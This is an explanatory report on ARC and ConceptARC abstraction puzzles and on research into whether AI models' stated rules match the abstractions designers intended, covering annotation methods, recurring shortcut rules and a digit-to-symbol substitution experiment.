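# Whether AI models solve abstraction puzzles using the abstractions humans intend

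## Grid puzzles, hidden rules and what "intended" means

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of visual puzzles that researchers use to compare abstract reasoning in people and AI systems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The usual score depends only on the final grid, so a solver can get full marks with a rule that the puzzle's designer did not intend. Some researchers now study how often AI models do this by having them write down the rule as well as the grid.

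*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced the corpus, which has 1,000 puzzles, or "tasks". Each task consists of demonstrations, which are pairs of an input grid and its output grid (3.3 pairs on average), and usually one test grid, an input whose output the solver must supply. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver must choose the output's height and width and the colour of every cell, and a single wrong cell makes the answer incorrect. Chollet allowed three tries per test grid, with no feedback except "correct" or "incorrect".

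ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the competitions built on the corpus, explains in its *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* that the task files store each grid as lists of integers. People normally see these integers as colours, while language models normally get the digits themselves, from 0 to 9. This is the textual setting. In the visual setting, the model gets an image instead. The difference matters because digits have an order that colours lack.

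### What the puzzles take for granted

Chollet argued that a fair comparison between people and machines requires both to start from similar knowledge. So he listed the knowledge his tasks assume, which he called priors, and kept language and pictures of real things out of the tasks. The list follows "core knowledge", a hypothesis from psychology that humans have a few systems for understanding the world that are innate or develop very early.

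Chollet's list starts with objectness. A solver should see a patch of touching cells, or of cells in one colour, as a single object that persists when noise or another object partly covers it, and that can push or stop other objects on contact. The list then covers number (counting, comparing and sorting by size, with quantities below about ten) and basic geometry (lines, symmetry, rotation, inside and outside, copying). It also includes goal-directedness, which means seeing the two grids as the start and end of a purposeful process, though Chollet thought solvers might manage without it.

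Chollet's list does not include a preference for simple rules. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, add it as a pragmatic assumption behind the puzzles: if a simple combination of core ideas fits the demonstrations, it is a better description than a complicated one. Chollet sketched a possible ARC solver that ranks candidate rules by simplicity or likelihood, but he did not expect the simplest program that fits the demonstrations to work well on the test grid. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a rule's simplicity depends on the vocabulary used to express it. For example, "sort the values" is a single instruction in most programming languages but means nothing to somebody looking at a strip of red, blue and green cells.

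### Why a few examples never fix one rule

Solvers need such preferences because the demonstrations alone don't determine the rule. In a very small case, every input is a row of three cells and every output is a single cell, with ten possible colours for each cell. There are 10³ = 1,000 possible inputs. If a rule is any assignment of an output colour to each input, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules. Three demonstrations with different inputs fix three of the thousand assignments and leave 10⁹⁹⁷ rules that fit perfectly.

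If any other row is used as the test grid, exactly a tenth of the surviving rules turn it blue, a tenth turn it red, and so on through the ten colours. More demonstrations reduce the number of surviving rules but don't change these proportions, unless one of the demonstrations is the test row itself. So if every rule counted equally, the examples would provide no evidence about the answer.

Nearly all of these rules are lookup tables that nobody would think of stating. A shared sense of which rules are natural makes the puzzle solvable. Two solvers who differ on what is natural can agree on every demonstration but give different answers for the next grid. Chollet conceded a mild version of this problem when he allowed three tries, partly because a task might be "slightly ambiguous".

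The intended rule is the transformation the designer had in mind, stated in the concepts the puzzle was built to test. The demonstrations are only partial evidence of it. Whether machines should find that rule or just one that works is a separate dispute.

### ConceptARC

It is hard to tell from the original corpus which rule a solver used to reach an answer. Many tasks mix several ideas. One of Chollet's examples combines extending a line, turning at obstacles and reaching a goal efficiently. Nearly all the published tasks also have just one test grid. As Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) pointed out in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, a solver that gets a counting puzzle right may have used some other strategy that happened to work on that grid.

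*Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022) had already provided some evidence for the worry by testing the program that came second in a 2020 ARC competition. The researchers picked tasks that the program had solved, identified the concept a person might have used, and wrote new tasks around the same concept. One original task was, in effect, to "select the colour of the topmost stripe", and another was to "move all objects to the red boundary". With three guesses per task, the program solved 29% of the new tasks about top and bottom and 8% of those about boundaries. It scored 19% on ARC's hidden test set, so solving one boundary puzzle was a poor guide to whether it could solve another.

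ConceptARC applies that approach to 16 concepts, among them "inside and outside", "count", "order" and "same and different". Moskvichev and colleagues wrote ten tasks by hand for each concept, each with three test grids, for 480 test grids in all. (Beger and colleagues count each test grid as a separate task.) The tasks within a group vary. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver must keep only objects with the same shape; in another, only lines with the same orientation. In a third, a grey line splits the grid in two, and the solver must copy both halves if they are identical and only the left half if they are not. A solver that completes most of the tasks in this group probably has a fairly general grasp of sameness.

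The designers also kept the tasks easy for people. Moskvichev and colleagues gave 415 participants three guesses per test grid, and average accuracy ranged from 83% on the concept "order" to 97% on "clean up". The best competition program, which searched for a sequence of hand-written grid operations that reproduced the demonstrations, scored between 23% and 77% depending on the concept. OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, scored no higher than 33% on any concept.

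These puzzles suit a study of rules mainly because each is built around one named concept, so anyone reading a solver's stated rule knows what to look for. A rule for an "inside and outside" puzzle, for example, should involve containment in some form. One weakness is that the designers relied on their own intuitions about human core concepts. The participants' high accuracy is a partial check on those intuitions, since people who didn't know the designers mostly produced the same grids.

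### The middle colour

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the input is a one-dimensional strip of cells and the output is a single cell. A human participant described the rule as "Select the colour that is in the middle of the input." OpenAI's o3 described the same rule in more technical terms, as returning the list element whose index is half the list's length, rounded down.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, given the same puzzle as digits, stated a different rule: of the values that appear least often, return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a very similar rule. Beger and colleagues found that both rules fitted all the demonstrations and that both models produced the correct output grid. The usual scoring method gives both answers the same credit as the human one.

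A few rows invented for this report show when the two rules give the same output and when they don't. In ARC's usual colour code, 1 is blue, 2 red, 3 green, 4 yellow, 6 magenta, 8 cyan and 9 brown.

| Input row | Middle cell | Second smallest of the least frequent values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 4 3 4 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 1 3 8 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 1 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 4 4 1 2 | 4 | 2 |

If the first three rows were used as demonstrations, no solver could tell from them which rule was meant. In 4 4 3 4 4, green (3) is the only colour that appears once, so the frequency rule returns it, but it is also the middle cell. In 6 1 3 8 9, every value appears once, and the second-smallest, 3, is also the middle cell.

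The fourth row is the first row with its blue and red cells swapped, so the middle cell is now blue. The three values still appear once each and sort to 1, 2, 3, so Claude's rule still returns 2, which is red. The rules also give different answers on the last row, but for another reason. Yellow is in the middle but appears three times, so the frequency rule discards it and chooses between blue and red.

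If a row has three different colours placed at random, its middle cell holds the second smallest value one time in three, so three such demonstrations would all agree with Claude's rule about one time in 27. Such a coincidence is unlikely for a single rule picked in advance, but a model that tries many candidate rules has a good chance of finding one that fits by accident. Rows like 4 4 3 4 4 make this even easier because the two rules always agree on them.

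Swapping colours also gives "intended" a meaning that does not depend on how a rule is phrased. The designers meant the digits that stand for colours to be arbitrary labels, except for black, which by convention marks the background. If red and blue are swapped throughout this puzzle, the person's rule still picks the same position in the strip, but Claude's may pick a different one. The rule from o3 is phrased in terms of lists and indices, but it still finds the middle under any colouring. Beger and colleagues accordingly classed it as capturing the intended abstraction, and Claude's as correct but unintended.

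### Performance and competence

Beger and colleagues describe the gap between the grid and the rule using cognitive science's distinction between performance and competence. Performance is what a subject visibly does, such as the score on a test, while competence is the underlying general ability that the test is supposed to measure. Claude performed perfectly on the middle-colour puzzle, but if it really followed the rule it stated, its answer is no evidence that it grasps "middle". Conversely, a solver might understand that the top and bottom objects have to go, but score zero because it misplaced one cell while redrawing the rest.

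In most AI evaluations, researchers report the score and treat it as a measure of the ability being tested. Chollet himself cautioned in 2019 that nobody had yet established that ARC scores predict anything outside ARC, and that a corpus of 1,000 tasks with overlapping ideas might be solvable by shortcuts that need no intelligence.

The question became pressing in December 2024, when a pre-release version of o3 scored 76% on a set of 100 ARC tasks at low effort and 88% at high effort. The best program in that year's competition had reached about 54% on a different hidden set, and average human accuracy on the somewhat easier public tasks was 64%. Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough". The scores measured only whether the output grids were correct. As far as Beger and colleagues knew, no one had checked whether o3 and similar systems were using the intended abstractions or exploiting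 accidental patterns in the demonstrations.

Scores have since come close to the maximum. The original corpus is now called ARC-AGI-1, and ARC-AGI-2 has newer tasks in the same format. ARC Prize's *Results* page for November 2026 lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, with the best Google and Anthropic models level on the first and within about two points on the second. Smaller systems now score nearly as high. In ARC Prize's annual competition, where programs run offline on limited hardware, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 (ARC Prize's 2025 results) to 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an open-source model and four graphics processors. The entry's agents write and test transformation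 programs, so in this case the rule exists as code that a person could read.

ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100% with software that preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. But with the standard setup that ARC Prize uses to compare companies, Faisal reports 70.3% for the same model and a best result of 81.2%, for Claude Fable 5.2. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* had found a similar gap for an earlier model, 62.7% against 99.9%.

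ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are still scored by counting matching grids. Beger and colleagues examined the rules of models from 2025 and tested no later models, so their findings cannot show which rules models used to get the near-perfect scores of late 2026.

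## How researchers collect and judge the rules that models state

Beger and colleagues asked each model to return a rule together with an output grid, and members of the team then read and judged the rules. The team first posted the study in October 2025 as *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, and revised and retitled it in October 2026. The revised version includes two checks on the method, which measure how often people who judge the same rule agree and how often a model states the same kind of rule when given the same puzzle again.

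### A rule and a grid in one answer

In the textual setting, the researchers used the prompt from ARC Prize's test of the pre-release o3. It consists of an instruction to find the common rule, the demonstrations and test grid as rows of digits, and a request for a short structured reply with the fields "rule" and then "grid". In the visual setting, the model gets one image with the demonstrations and another with the test grid. It still has to write its output grid as digits, so it must also convert each colour to the right number.

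A reasoning model writes this reply after a long stretch of reasoning, so the order of the two fields doesn't guarantee that the model used the stated rule to produce the grid.

The team read the rules stated by three reasoning models: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They ran o3 at low and medium reasoning effort, OpenAI's settings for how much the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI doesn't publish how much reasoning each setting allows, so the researchers gave Claude and Gemini a budget of 16,000 tokens (word fragments) as a rough equivalent of medium effort. They left out high effort because of the cost.

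The researchers also ran the models with and without Python, using prompts that either forbade code or allowed it "if needed". A model with Python can compute the output grid instead of writing it out cell by cell. In the visual setting, the models also used image-processing libraries to read the grids.

The team judged o3's rules in all eight combinations of textual or visual input, low or medium effort, and Python or no Python. For Claude and Gemini, they judged only the rules produced at medium effort with Python, for both textual and visual input. These twelve sets of answers to the 480 test grids total 5,760 answers. The team also tested OpenAI's smaller o4-mini and three models without long reasoning, but did not judge their rules. The best of those three got under 15% of the grids right from text and almost none from images.

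The researchers presented each test grid in a new conversation, counted only one attempt, and required the output grid to be in the requested format. If they had also accepted correct grids in other formats, Claude's accuracy in the textual setting with Python would have risen from 55.0% to 59.2%, while o3's and Gemini's would not have changed.

All these results come from one prompt for each kind of input. The researchers did not try other wordings, such as asking for the simplest rule or for a rule about objects, and they acknowledge that a different prompt might produce better answers.

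### Three classes of rule

The team sorted the rules into three classes. An incorrect rule fails on at least one demonstration. A rule that works on all of them is correct-intended if it captures the abstraction the puzzle was built around and correct-unintended if it does not. In the revised version, the team set aside missing, unresponsive and unclear rules as "not classified".

The rules stated for one puzzle in the "top and bottom" group fell into all three classes. Each input shows several shapes arranged vertically, and the solver must remove the highest and the lowest. A human participant's rule was to copy the grid and then "remove the topmost and bottom-most shapes". The team classed this rule and Claude's as correct-intended, Gemini's as correct-unintended, and o3's as incorrect.

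*Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, the study's earlier workshop version by Beger, Fu and colleagues, covered only o3. Its poster includes a rule that o3 proposed for this puzzle: "Delete every color region that touches any edge of the grid". The rule gives the wrong result on the first and third demonstrations, but o3's output grid was correct.

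This is possible because the class of a rule depends on the demonstrations, while the score depends on the test grid. The table shows a made-up version of the puzzle with two demonstrations. Each number is a shape's size in cells, and an asterisk marks a shape that touches the edge of the grid.

| Grid | Shapes from top to bottom | "Remove the top and bottom shapes" | "Remove the two smallest shapes" | "Remove shapes touching an edge" |
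|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | red 3, green 8, blue 4 | red, blue | red, blue | none |
| Demonstration 2 | blue 2*, green 6, yellow 7, red 5* | blue, red | blue, red | blue, red |
| Test grid | green 6*, red 3, blue 4* | green, blue | red, blue | green, blue |

The size rule fits both demonstrations, so it is correct-unintended, but a solver that stated it would not score a point because the rule removes the wrong shapes from the test grid. The edge rule is incorrect because it fails on the first demonstration, yet a solver that stated it would score a point because it gets the test grid right.

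Checking whether a rule fits the demonstrations takes care, but deciding whether it captures the intended abstraction takes more judgement, because a rule can describe a concept in unfamiliar terms. The team accepted o3's formula for the middle of a list as a description of "middle", but did not accept Gemini's rule for an "inside and outside" puzzle. That rule turned a magenta cell black if the cell had a black neighbour connected to the grid's border through other black cells. The team thought it substituted local connections for containment.

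The formula finds the middle of any strip with an odd number of cells, but Gemini's rule would miss some cells that are plainly outside. In a solid magenta block three cells wide and three high, for example, the centre cell has only magenta neighbours and would stay magenta. This difference supports the decision, which can look harsh because a programmer might well define "outside" in a similar way. To class such a rule, the annotator has to think of grids that are not in the puzzle.

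Researchers always judge a stated rule against the puzzle designers' own idea of the puzzle, which is unreliable in a few cases. Moskvichev and colleagues found that a small number of their test grids had more than one reasonable answer, so a sensible rule for one of those puzzles may count as unintended. Beger and colleagues found a misplaced cell in a demonstration of one "order" puzzle, though excluding that puzzle changed the accuracy figures by half a point at most.

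Some evidence indicates that outsiders recognise the concepts. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts and asked an independent annotator to match each puzzle to a concept. The annotator chose the intended one in 96.75% of cases. This suggests that the concepts are clear enough, although only one person did the matching, choosing from a fixed list, and the puzzles were not the original ones. The exercise also didn't test harder decisions like the one about Gemini's rule.

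### How well the annotators agreed

For the main results, one annotator labelled each rule and a second person reviewed the label. The team discussed unclear cases until they reached consensus. To measure how much the labels depend on who assigns them, four annotators also labelled a set of 192 rules. They agreed 84.8% of the time on average, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70.

Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. If most rules are correct-intended, two people who assign labels at random, but use that label most of the time, will often agree. The formula is

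κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Suppose two annotators each label 65% of rules correct-intended, 20% correct-unintended and 15% incorrect. If they assigned these labels at random, they would agree in 0.65² + 0.20² + 0.15² = 48.5% of cases. With an observed agreement of 84.8%, kappa is (0.848 − 0.485) / (1 − 0.485), or about 0.70. This means their agreement is about 70% of the way from chance to perfect.

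Two annotators working alone would disagree on about 15 rules in 100, or about 73 in a full set of 480. The labels used for the main results should be somewhat more reliable, because a second reader reviewed each one. Still, inconsistent labelling could explain a difference of two or three percentage points between two models' shares of intended rules.

Agreement among annotators also can't reveal a bias they all share. Two of the study's authors, Arseny Moskvichev and Melanie Mitchell, helped design ConceptARC. Their involvement helps the team know what the designers intended, but it makes the judging less independent. The team has published all the rules with their labels, so anyone can check a decision.

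### The same puzzle three times

The researchers ran the reasoning models at a sampling temperature of 1.0, a setting at which a model picks its words partly at random. The same prompt can therefore produce a different rule and a different grid from one run to the next.

To see how much this matters, Beger and colleagues took the first puzzle from each of the 16 concept groups, with all three of its test grids. They gave each model these 48 test grids three times, as text, at medium effort and without Python. The table shows the results in percent.

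| | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output grid | 74.3 | 61.1 | 68.8 |
| Correct-intended rule | 59.9 | 59.0 | 56.1 |
| Correct-unintended rule | 31.7 | 19.4 | 36.4 |
| Incorrect rule | 8.5 | 18.8 | 7.6 |
| Grid right in all three passes or wrong in all three | 81.3 | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| Rule in the same class every time | 54.3 | 54.2 | 56.4 |
| Average agreement between two passes on the rule label | 68.1 | 66.0 | 70.9 |

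The totals are fairly stable, with 95% confidence intervals that extend about three to six points in each direction. The researchers computed these intervals by resampling the answers within each test grid, so they reflect the variation between runs and not the choice of puzzles. But the accuracies are within three points of the same models' scores in a single run on all 480 test grids (77.1%, 60.2% and 66.0%), which suggests that the 48 were not unusual.

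The labels for individual test grids are much less stable. All three passes got the same label in only 54% to 56% of cases. Annotators may account for some of the changes, but probably not most, because two annotators labeling the same rule disagreed about 15% of the time, while two passes of the same model got different labels 29% to 34% of the time.

The puzzle still makes a large difference. If o3's label on each pass were drawn at random according to the overall shares in the table, all three passes would match for about 25% of puzzles. They actually match for 54%. So o3 regularly finds the intended rule for some puzzles and regularly misses it for others, while for many the outcome depends on the run.

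A label for a single puzzle describes one answer and is weak evidence of what the model can do. On the "top and bottom" puzzle, for example, in the textual setting at medium effort without Python, o3 proposed to "remove any object that intersects either the topmost or bottommost non-empty row", which the team classed as correct-intended. So o3's other rule for this puzzle, about the edges of the grid, was a poor answer but not evidence that o3 can't pick out the top and bottom objects.

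In the textual setting with medium effort and Python, about 57% of o3's rules were correct-intended. The model stated a correct-intended rule in at least one of its four textual settings for 412 of the 480 test grids, or 86%. The second figure is generous because it takes the best of four attempts. A model that finds the intended rule once in four tries grasps the concept to some extent, but not reliably.

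### Where the human rules came from

For comparison, the team used unpublished explanations from the study in which Moskvichev and colleagues introduced ConceptARC. Those researchers recruited people through the online platforms Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. In a session of about 45 minutes, most participants worked on 17 puzzles, including two for practice and three very simple ones that served as attention checks. Participants saw the grids as coloured images, built their answers in an editor and got only one of the three test grids for each puzzle.

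The participants described their solution in words only after producing a correct grid. Of the 482 people who started, the researchers excluded 55 because their explanations were empty or meaningless (such as "Nice") and 12 because they failed at least two attention checks.

Beger and colleagues kept only people's first attempts, to match the single attempt they gave the models. People got 73% of the grids right on these attempts. For about 19% of the correct grids, the explanation was missing or too unclear to classify, which left 2,456 labeled human rules.

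The human rules are not perfectly comparable to the models' rules. They include none from people who got the grid wrong, so the fair comparison is with model rules that accompany correct grids. Unlike the models, people also knew their grid was right when they wrote their explanations. The researchers removed people who explained themselves badly but applied no similar filter to the models. Excluding inattentive participants is reasonable, but it probably makes the human rules look a little better.

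The annotators could probably often tell which rules came from people, because many human explanations mention the editor, with phrases like "Press the Copy button". An annotator who expects people to use the intended concept might read a vague human rule more generously than a vague rule from a model.

### Newer models and automated judges

No published study seems to have repeated this kind of hand-labelling with 2026 models. The work is slow because testing one new model in four settings would add almost 2,000 rules to read, so researchers have looked for ways to label the rules without human readers.

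Beger and colleagues tried using a language model instead of people to judge the stated rules, but did not find the results good enough. This approach worked better in *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a test in which models infer hidden rules from text games. The language model Qwen3.5-27B compares each stated rule with the true one and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points. Two people scored 99 of the same rules, and the model's scores agreed with each person's about as closely as the two people's scores agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.84 and 0.79 between the model and each person, and 0.795 between the two people.

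But this judge has an easier job, because it only has to decide how close a rule comes to a known answer. A judge of ARC rules must also recognise a rule that is nothing like the known answer but still fits every demonstration, which requires applying the rule to the grids.

Researchers can automate the judging if models write their rules as programs. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) had five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, write their rules in Python. The researchers ran each program on the demonstrations, the original test grid and about 300 further pairs. Nobody has to read the rules, and the extra pairs catch many rules that fit the demonstrations by accident. This method also changes what "intended" means, because a program passes if it gives the right grids, whether it works with objects or with list positions. People still have to judge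 what the designers meant when they decide which new pairs are fair examples of the rule.

Researchers can also look for a rule when the solver hasn't stated one. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) started from wrong output grids produced by people and by open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For each puzzle, they took a program that solves it and had a language model propose small edits. They kept every edited version that produced exactly the solver's wrong grid.

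After leaving out trivial errors, the researchers found at least one edited program that reproduced the wrong grid for 49% of the human errors they examined. The method can therefore be used to study solvers that give no explanation, or one that isn't trusted. It is less suited to correct grids, because the unedited program already reproduces them. Wrong grids often don't identify a single rule either. When the search succeeded on a human error, it typically found two different programs that fit.

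## Correct grids produced by unintended rules

Models stated unintended rules for correct grids often enough to matter for the scores. With text input, medium effort and Python, o3 produced the correct output for 363 of the 480 test grids. Beger and colleagues classed about 27% of the rules it stated for those grids as correct-unintended or incorrect. The share was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% for people.

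| | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grids out of 480 | 363 | 290 | 264 |
| with a correct-intended rule | 72.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% |
| with a correct-unintended rule | 20.9% | 19.7% | 9.5% |
| with an incorrect rule | 6.3% | 7.9% | 9.1% |
| with a rule the team could not classify | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |

All three models have a similar share of incorrect rules, so Claude's lower total comes from its correct-unintended ones.

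However, Claude and o3 stated the intended rule about equally often across all 480 test grids, right or wrong. Converting the percentages back into counts gives 276 for Claude and 275 for o3. When it missed the intended rule, o3 was more likely than Claude to state an unintended rule that still fit the demonstrations (137 against 70) and less likely to state an incorrect one (65 against 102).

The usual scoring, which checks a single test grid, penalises a little under half of o3's and Gemini's unintended rules. Of o3's 137 unintended rules, 76 (55%) came with a correct grid, compared with 264 of its 275 intended rules (96%). Gemini's figures were almost the same, at 54% and 95%.

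### More reasoning and Python

The table gives o3's results for text input at low and medium effort, with and without Python. The last three columns count the rules for all 480 test grids.

| o3 setting | Correct grids | Share of these without an intended rule | Intended rules | Unintended rules | Incorrect rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 328 | 27.7% | 257 | 99 | 118 |
| Medium effort | 370 | 31.6% | 262 | 136 | 81 |
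| Low effort, Python | 326 | 32.5% | 230 | 133 | 100 |
| Medium effort, Python | 363 | 27.3% | 275 | 137 | 65 |

Extra reasoning helped o3 more than Python did in finding rules that work on all the demonstrations. Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium added 42 such rules without Python and 49 with it. Giving o3 Python added 7 at low effort and 14 at medium effort.

It is much less clear whether the extra rules were the intended ones. Without Python, o3 gave 37 fewer incorrect rules with the additional effort, 37 more unintended ones and only five more intended ones. With Python, nearly all the gain was in intended rules. Neither pattern is reliable, because the researchers ran each setting once and o3 often states a different kind of rule when given the same puzzle again. But in every setting, between 27% and 33% of correct grids came without an intended rule. A higher score after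 longer reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at finding the intended abstraction.

### Recurring kinds of unintended rule

Beger and colleagues describe six recurring kinds of unintended rule. They don't report how common each kind is, and a single rule can belong to more than one.

Many rules treat the digits that encode colours as numbers. In one "above and below" puzzle, o3's rule starts from every cell with the highest-numbered non-zero colour, then moves up the column, painting over cells of the other colour until the run ends. The designers wanted the solver to notice which cells are out of place. In both demonstrations, those cells happen to have the higher-numbered colour, so o3's rule picks out the same cells.

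A simplified, made-up version shows how this can go wrong. If a block of blue cells (1) contains one red cell (2), both rules turn the cells above it red. The table shows what happens when the two colours swap places.

| Input | Extend the odd cell's colour upwards | o3's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 2 2 | 2 1 2 | 2 2 2 |
| 2 2 2 | 2 1 2 | 2 2 2 |
| 2 1 2 | 2 1 2 | 2 2 2 |
| 2 2 2 | 2 2 2 | 2 2 2 |

The largest colour is now the colour of the block. The blue cell has a red cell under it, so o3's rule paints the blue cell red. The blue cell therefore disappears instead of growing into a line.

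Gemini's rule for the "top and bottom" puzzle also used the digits. It sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour number and removed the first two. Beger and colleagues found rules like these especially common in puzzles where the solver must choose or overwrite colours according to their position.

Another kind of rule uses only a cell's immediate neighbours. One example is Gemini's "inside and outside" rule, which checked for a connection to the border. In a "clean up" puzzle, where the solver has to remove stray cells and keep the real objects, o3 gave each cell the majority colour of the four cells next to it. This removes an isolated stray cell, because all its neighbours have a different colour, and leaves the middle of a large object unchanged. But a yellow line one cell wide on a black background would lose both ends, since each end cell has three black neighbours and one yellow.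 A two-by-two stray clump would survive, because half of each cell's neighbours belong to the clump.

Some rules are long algorithms with no visible connection to the concept. In an "extract objects" puzzle, the solver must pick out one copy of a repeating pattern. Working from images, o3 treated the most common colour as background, deleted it from every row and closed the gaps. It then looked for the shortest stretch of cells that repeats to form each row, trimmed all rows to the length of the longest one, and did the same for blocks of rows.

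The procedure isolates one copy in every demonstration, but it would fail on a mostly black grid with two solid two-by-two red squares side by side. Without the background, each occupied row is a run of four red cells, and the shortest stretch that repeats to form it is a single red cell. The two rows are also identical, so the procedure would output one red cell instead of a square.

Beger and colleagues suggest that models find such rules by searching through more complicated descriptions after simpler ideas have failed. This is plausible, because a wider search finds more rules that fit the examples by coincidence. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), which presents an ARC solver that searches for programs, makes the same point about larger program spaces, but adds that harder tasks may need longer explanations. A rule's length alone therefore doesn't prove that it is accidental.

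Claude used density as a substitute for depth. In one "top and bottom in 3D" puzzle, coloured shapes partly cover one another and the solver must identify the one at the bottom. Claude picked the colour with the lowest density, meaning its number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle that encloses them. This tends to work because a shape that lies under others loses visible cells, while its enclosing rectangle often stays the same size. If a solid red square covers one corner of a larger blue square, blue has the lower density and is also at the bottom.

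The rule fails when the shape on top is thin. In this made-up grid, a red cross (2) lies over a blue square (1):

```
0 0 2 0 0
0 1 2 1 0
2 2 2 2 2
0 1 2 1 0
0 0 2 0 0
```

The red cross fills 9 of the 25 cells in its rectangle (36%), and the visible part of the blue square fills 4 of 9 (44%). Claude's rule would therefore put the cross at the bottom, whereas a person would see the blue square continuing behind the cross.

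Beger and colleagues found that the density rule would also work on the puzzle's other test grids, so scoring all three grids would not have exposed it. This is one reason researchers have begun to test rules on hundreds of generated grids.

A rule can also treat each demonstration as a separate case. In a "complete the shape" puzzle, a grey template shows what the finished coloured shape should look like. o3 ignored the template and linked each final shape to the number of coloured cells in that demonstration. A test grid with a new number of coloured cells would match none of these cases. The same rule removed the template by deleting the most frequent colour, which happened to be grey in every demonstration.

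Finally, some puzzles have so few plausible outputs that a solver can guess the right one. In one "horizontal and vertical" puzzle, the output seems to need a cyan line either along the top or down the right side, depending on the orientation of the coloured shapes. o3's rule depended instead on whether the grid already contained a cyan cell. With two plausible outputs, an irrelevant criterion like this gives the right grid about half the time. It would get all three of a puzzle's test grids right about one time in eight, if its successes were independent.

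### Which concepts attract them

Unintended rules are much more common for some concepts than for others. Beger and colleagues took all the rules that fitted the demonstrations, including those that came with a wrong grid, and calculated what share were unintended. In the textual setting the share averaged 29.8%, with a standard deviation of 16.4 points across the concepts. It was highest for "top and bottom in 3D" (70.6%), followed by "clean up" (52.3%) and "horizontal and vertical" (45.1%).

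Few of the rules for the 3D puzzles mentioned one thing lying on top of another. Most relied on features such as density or on where the shapes' enclosing rectangles meet. In the "clean up" puzzles, the models could often recognise simple patterns of alternating lines but had trouble with individual objects. They also used the same few techniques for many concepts: enclosing rectangles, connections between neighbouring cells, and paths to the edge of the grid.

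The researchers suggest that the models seem to lack a strong prior for objectness. A solver that sees a grid as a set of objects would readily think of the description "the blue square is underneath", while one that works cell by cell has to look for a statistic that happens to give the same answer. The models' rules also mention cells, rows and values more often than people's rules do, which supports this explanation.

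Difficulty could explain part of the pattern. With medium effort and Python, o3's accuracy from text was lowest on the 3D and "clean up" puzzles, at 53% and 47%, so a model may resort to shortcuts when it can't find the intended rule. But o3 got 70% of the "horizontal and vertical" grids right, the same as for "copy" and "order", so difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The text format could also be responsible. Two cells that touch vertically are a whole row apart in a list of digits, so a model has to work out which cells form an object, while a person sees it at a glance. The format doesn't seem to be the only cause, since the unintended share was still 62.5% for the 3D puzzles and 40% for "clean up" when the models got images. However, models often misread images, and Beger and colleagues caution that a rule based on a misread grid can look like a shortcut. The weak prior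 remains a reasonable hypothesis, but nobody has tested it separately from these other causes.

### Replacing the digits with symbols

The rules about "largest colours" led Beger and colleagues to test more directly whether models depend on the digits. In the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, they replaced each digit with its own symbol, so every puzzle kept the same rule and answer. For example, 0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark and 2 an ampersand. They gave both versions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at medium effort, with the same prompt, and ran everything twice.

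| | Correct with digits | Correct with symbols | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first pass | 77.2% | 63.2% | 14.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1, second pass | 80.8% | 67.1% | 13.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, first pass | 22.5% | 16.8% | 5.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, second pass | 23.5% | 13.5% | 10.0 |

On ARC-AGI-1, the drop is several times larger than the difference of about four points between two passes with the same encoding. On ARC-AGI-2, the drop varies more but is larger in proportion to the score. GPT-5.2 lost a quarter of its correct answers in the first pass and more than 40% in the second.

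Beger and colleagues, who call the experiment preliminary, conclude that training on ARC tasks has caused models such as GPT-5.2 to overfit to the digits, learning things that help with this encoding but not with the same puzzles in another form. They add that GPT-5.2 may be using numerical shortcuts like those they found in ConceptARC, and that such shortcuts would not work with symbols because no symbol is "larger" than another.

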